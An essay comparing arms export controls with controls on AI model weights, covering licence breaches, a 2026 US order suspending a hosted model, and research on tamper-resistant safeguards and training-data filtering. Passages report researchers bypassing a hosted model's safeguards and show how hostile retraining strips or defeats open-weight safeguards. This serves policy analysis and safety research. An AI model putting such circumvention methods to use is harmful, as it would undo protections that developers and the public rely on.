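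Model weights don't wear out, so a published model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release, even if newer models soon overtake it. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A published model becomes less dangerous only if the people it might harm improve their defences, for example by fixing the software flaws it can find.

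The comparison also overstates the danger of most model weights. Unlike a loitering munition, which has no civilian use, a language model has many, and it harms nobody until someone acts on its output. An army that downloads a model still has to build or buy the drones and explosives. Refusing to release a model therefore usually deprives the public of more benefits than refusing to export a munition does, and often prevents less harm.

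### Military users and licence terms

The best-known case of military use in breach of a licence involves Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, whose terms forbade use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an older Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its terms, but it had no way to withdraw the model, and the researchers had little reason to fear a lawsuit in an American court.

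In the same month, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, which until then had been subject to its ban on military use. The clause had restrained companies that worried about their legal position, but not a foreign military institute. Concern for its reputation was probably part of why Germany obeyed Switzerland's ammunition clause, but an anonymous user of model weights has no such concern.

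A licence for model weights is also a weaker promise than an end-use certificate, even on paper, because it is a private agreement with a company. The user's government has promised nothing, and the developer's government has no treaty partner to confront.

Many developers don't ask users to promise to avoid military use. Lawfare reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which requires users to keep a copyright notice but doesn't limit what they use the model for. An army could therefore build the model into a weapon without breaking the licence. Other labs have changed their licences from one model to the next. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, the Chinese arms manufacturer, had unveiled a military vehicle that used a model from the lab DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's licences forbade military use, but the licence for its R1 model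 did not, so whether Norinco broke a licence depends on which model it used.

### Access as a form of continuing support

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can close a user's account, change the model's safeguards and see what users do. Anthropic, an American developer, required customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Arms exporters usually know which army has a weapon but not what it did with it. Few get evidence as good as this customer data, though a developer may not know who sent the requests it reads.

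The US government ran into the second problem in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

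The order is well documented, though the government did not publish it at the time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's 30 June letter withdrawing the restrictions. Reports that the US government cut off foreign users are accurate but incomplete, because Americans lost access too.

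The government's reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who got around the safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. It then trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks.

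Within three weeks, a supplier had withdrawn a product from all its users, altered it and returned it. No arms exporter could have done this with a loitering munition, and it isn't possible with published weights either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws, and an American order could not have removed it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

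The episode also gave foreign customers the same worry that owners of American fighters have. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company in any country could download it and run it on its own hardware. A bank in Brazil may now prefer a slightly weaker model that no foreign government can switch off, just as an army may prefer a simpler munition without a lock.

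Hosting also lets a developer negotiate conditions with a named military buyer, at some commercial risk. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration reportedly told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announced a contract with the department at almost the same time. According to Hamamoto's *Military AI and Lethal Autonomous Weapons (LAWS)* (2026), OpenAI's contract also ruled out lethal autonomy without human approval, within a framework of lawful use. The department seems to have objected at least partly to how Anthropic imposed its conditions, which weakens the case as evidence that strict suppliers lose sales.

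### When the model is sealed inside a weapon

An exported munition with target recognition software is both a weapon and a copy of a model. In the hypothetical sale, a named government receives 1,000 munitions, each with its own serial number but all containing the same recognition file. Protecting the airframes from theft and protecting the file from copying are different tasks, and the exporter has to do both.

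A recognition model deployed in hundreds of expendable weapons will probably not stay secret for long. Suppose that the buyer fires 300 munitions in a war, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to explode and leaving the enemy a readable memory chip. On average the enemy recovers three, which is a trivial loss of weapons, but it needs only one to copy the model. The chance that it recovers at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Even if the chance for each munition is only 1 in 1,000, the enemy has about a 26 per cent chance of obtaining the model.

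The usual protection is to encrypt the file and keep the key inside the munition's processor. Giving each munition its own key makes a kill command safer but helps much less with secrecy, because all the munitions share the same file and a thief who extracts any one of the 1,000 keys can read it. Signed firmware does not solve this either, because it does not stop copied software from running on another computer.

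The enemy could use the copied recogniser to improve its own weapons. It could also test paint, nets and decoys against the software until it found a disguise that worked, which would make the buyer's remaining 700 munitions less useful. The seller could respond by retraining the recogniser and sending an update, so continuing support matters more for a munition's software than for its airframe. The seller could also limit the damage by having the control station load only the target classes a mission needs, shortly before launch. An enemy that captured a munition sent against radars would then learn nothing about how the software finds tanks.

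### What export law covers

SIPRI's 2026 paper on export controls for AI, by Kolja Brockmann, explains how existing rules apply to algorithms, training data and trained models. Most national control lists cover these only indirectly. A government can treat a model as software or as technology, and each category has its own test.

Software is controlled if an export control list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. A recognition model that a manufacturer trained to guide its own munition should meet the second test fairly easily. A general model that labels everyday photographs would not, even if an army could adapt it. States interpret the phrase differently, so one might require a licence for a model that another would not.

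In export controls, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and can include diagrams, models and manuals. A control applies only if the information is "required" for the controlled item to reach or exceed its controlled performance. SIPRI concludes that basic learning algorithms would rarely qualify, because they have so many other uses. Carefully labelled training images are a stronger candidate, because the labels show what the finished model is for. Many arms companies prepare their own data, which makes it easier for officials to decide whether it qualifies.

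Information in the public domain is generally exempt from both kinds of control, because a licence requirement achieves little once everyone can obtain the information. For AI models, this means that the widest form of release is the least regulated. A company can use the exemption by publishing a general model online. An arms manufacturer probably could not do the same with its munition's recogniser, because many governments would treat the upload itself as an unlicensed export.

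Governments can also require a licence for unlisted software if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. These catch-all controls depend on the exporter knowing where the software is going, and an exporter doesn't know that when the download is anonymous. Even a private transfer is hard to notice because nothing passes through customs. SIPRI says proving a violation can take specialised audits and digital forensics.

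In the invented sale, the seller would need a licence for the munitions and very likely for the recogniser. If the buyer's engineers instead downloaded a general vision model and trained it on pictures of tanks, nobody would have exported a weapon to them, and no end-use certificate would apply to the result. SIPRI suggests that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including integration into fully autonomous weapons, and that they widen controls on military users in high-risk destinations. Both measures would help more with private sales than with public downloads.

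### The rise and fall of the American weights control

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the American export control list for the first time, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted any whose weights the developer had published. Officials estimated that fewer than five models in the world met the description, according to Hamamoto.

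Exempting published models made sense because the government could realistically stop a company from sending secret weights abroad but could not stop foreigners from using a public file. The most capable models were also closed. Another article in Just Security argued that controls on open models would be easy to get around and would disrupt innovation, and that governments should instead decide how each model may be released based on its risks.

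The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, says the government had never enforced the rule. The replacement controls cover chips and remote access to them.

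No entry on the list now covers weights specifically, but the government can still restrict a particular model. The June order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a given activity. The department had often sent such notices about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. The order also treated foreign users of Fable 5 as if they had been given the model, although they only sent questions and received answers while the weights stayed where they were.

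The administration has since built an informal licensing system for new models. Arms exporters know which list to consult, but the administration had not published its framework for models by mid-October 2026. As Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

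China has proposed nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, which would apply to deploying certain models abroad but not to foreigners using them through the developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft therefore distinguishes between handing over a model and providing a service, which the American order in June did not. It would also prohibit exports of core technology from AI agents that serve national defence, and from large models trained on key sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

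The draft does not settle whether Chinese labs may keep publishing weights. In July President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while ensuring security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating his support for open source as a decision. The answer matters well beyond China because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

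### Can weights carry a lock?

Most of the locks proposed for munitions cannot work on published weights, because the software running the model would have to enforce them, and the user of an open model chooses that software. A tamper sensor can erase the secrets in a captured munition, but someone attacking a model can keep an untouched copy and start again after every failure.

A lock on weights therefore has to be trained into the model. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Hedlin notes that users of open-weight models can often remove such safeguards easily. Researchers have tried to build ones that are harder to remove.

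The best-known early attempt is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024). During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model to restore a dangerous ability. It then adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary performance. In the researchers' tests, the protected models withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining that quickly defeated earlier safeguards.

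But when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they found that small changes to the attack could make the protection fail. The training prepares a model for the attacks its developers thought of, but a real attacker can choose others. A physical lock on a weapon has the same weakness, but its maker can improve the next batch and update weapons already in service, whereas a developer can't update a model on a stranger's computer.

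### Leaving dangerous material out

A different approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data before training the model from scratch, so the model never learns it and an attacker has no hidden ability to uncover. The attacker has to teach the model that material instead, which takes data, computing power and some skill.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data automatically filtered to remove text about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the removed subject and about as well on others. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. This resistance was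 more than ten times what safeguards added after training provide.

300 million tokens is about 3,000 books, at roughly 100,000 tokens per book. Collecting that much specialised text would deter a casual user but not a state laboratory. *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. Filtering is therefore a real obstacle for people who lack the knowledge themselves, roughly as a good lock is on a stolen munition.

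Newer methods remove dangerous knowledge more precisely. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steer it into a small set of weights during training, which the developer can delete before release. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after an older method that makes a trained model forget. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

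If these methods work on much larger models, a developer could keep a full version on its servers and publish a reduced one. Arms exporters similarly sell weapons with weaker sensors or a shorter range than the versions their own forces use, as the United States did with the rocket launchers it altered for Ukraine.

A commercial release gave a more modest result. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of this open-weight model, released in October 2026. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

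Hacking ability is probably harder to prevent by filtering training data than knowledge of biological threats, which depends partly on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. Hacking relies heavily on general skill at reading and writing programs, which most developers want their models to have. As models become better programmers, removing texts about cyberattacks may slow the growth of their hacking ability without stopping it.

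Removal would be even less useful for controlling target recognition. A developer could leave every military vehicle out of a vision model's training images, but a few thousand ordinary labelled images may be enough to teach the model to recognize a new class of object. Every army at war has plenty of these images and can photograph more vehicles itself.

### The cases for releasing and for restricting weights

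An industry letter supporting open release, published by Microsoft (2026), says that anyone can inspect and modify an open-weight model and run it on their own infrastructure, which encourages competition and gives users more control over technology they rely on. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, also opposes a general ban in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries more about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, which they could do without publishing any weights.

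There is also a strategic argument for releasing weights. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's leadership in AI. Hedlin fears that the United States would leave the world market to China and wants it to develop safer open models. The same argument is made for selling armed drones to a buyer who could get Chinese ones, and it has a similar weakness here. An American drone sale at least brings promises and some influence over the buyer, whereas someone who downloads American weights makes no commitment that anybody can check. The benefit of releasing weights depends on whether the American model really is safer and whether people choose it over the alternatives.

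Supporters of restriction argue that a mistaken release can't be undone. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, a hosted model's developer can block it, but an open model's developer can only warn people. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes each open release as an uncontrolled experiment. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that governments test models and ban those that fail, including open ones. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a national ban would restrain only law-abiding companies and researchers. The article counters that a ban could still apply to the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them.

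Both sides of that exchange seem partly right. A ban after release could make a large model less convenient to find and run, especially for people who have to rent computing power. It would do little about small models or a state that already has the file and its own chips. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

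American free-speech law might also limit any licensing of weights, an objection that nobody raises to missile licences. Courts have not decided whether publishing weights is a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case it is.

Developers have options between releasing a model fully and withholding it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on safety that the developer has demonstrated. A developer could also offer a new model only through its own servers for six months, watch for misuse while it can still withdraw the model, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Open models are already four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so users might lose fairly little from such a delay. However,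 a rival could publish a similar model in the meantime.
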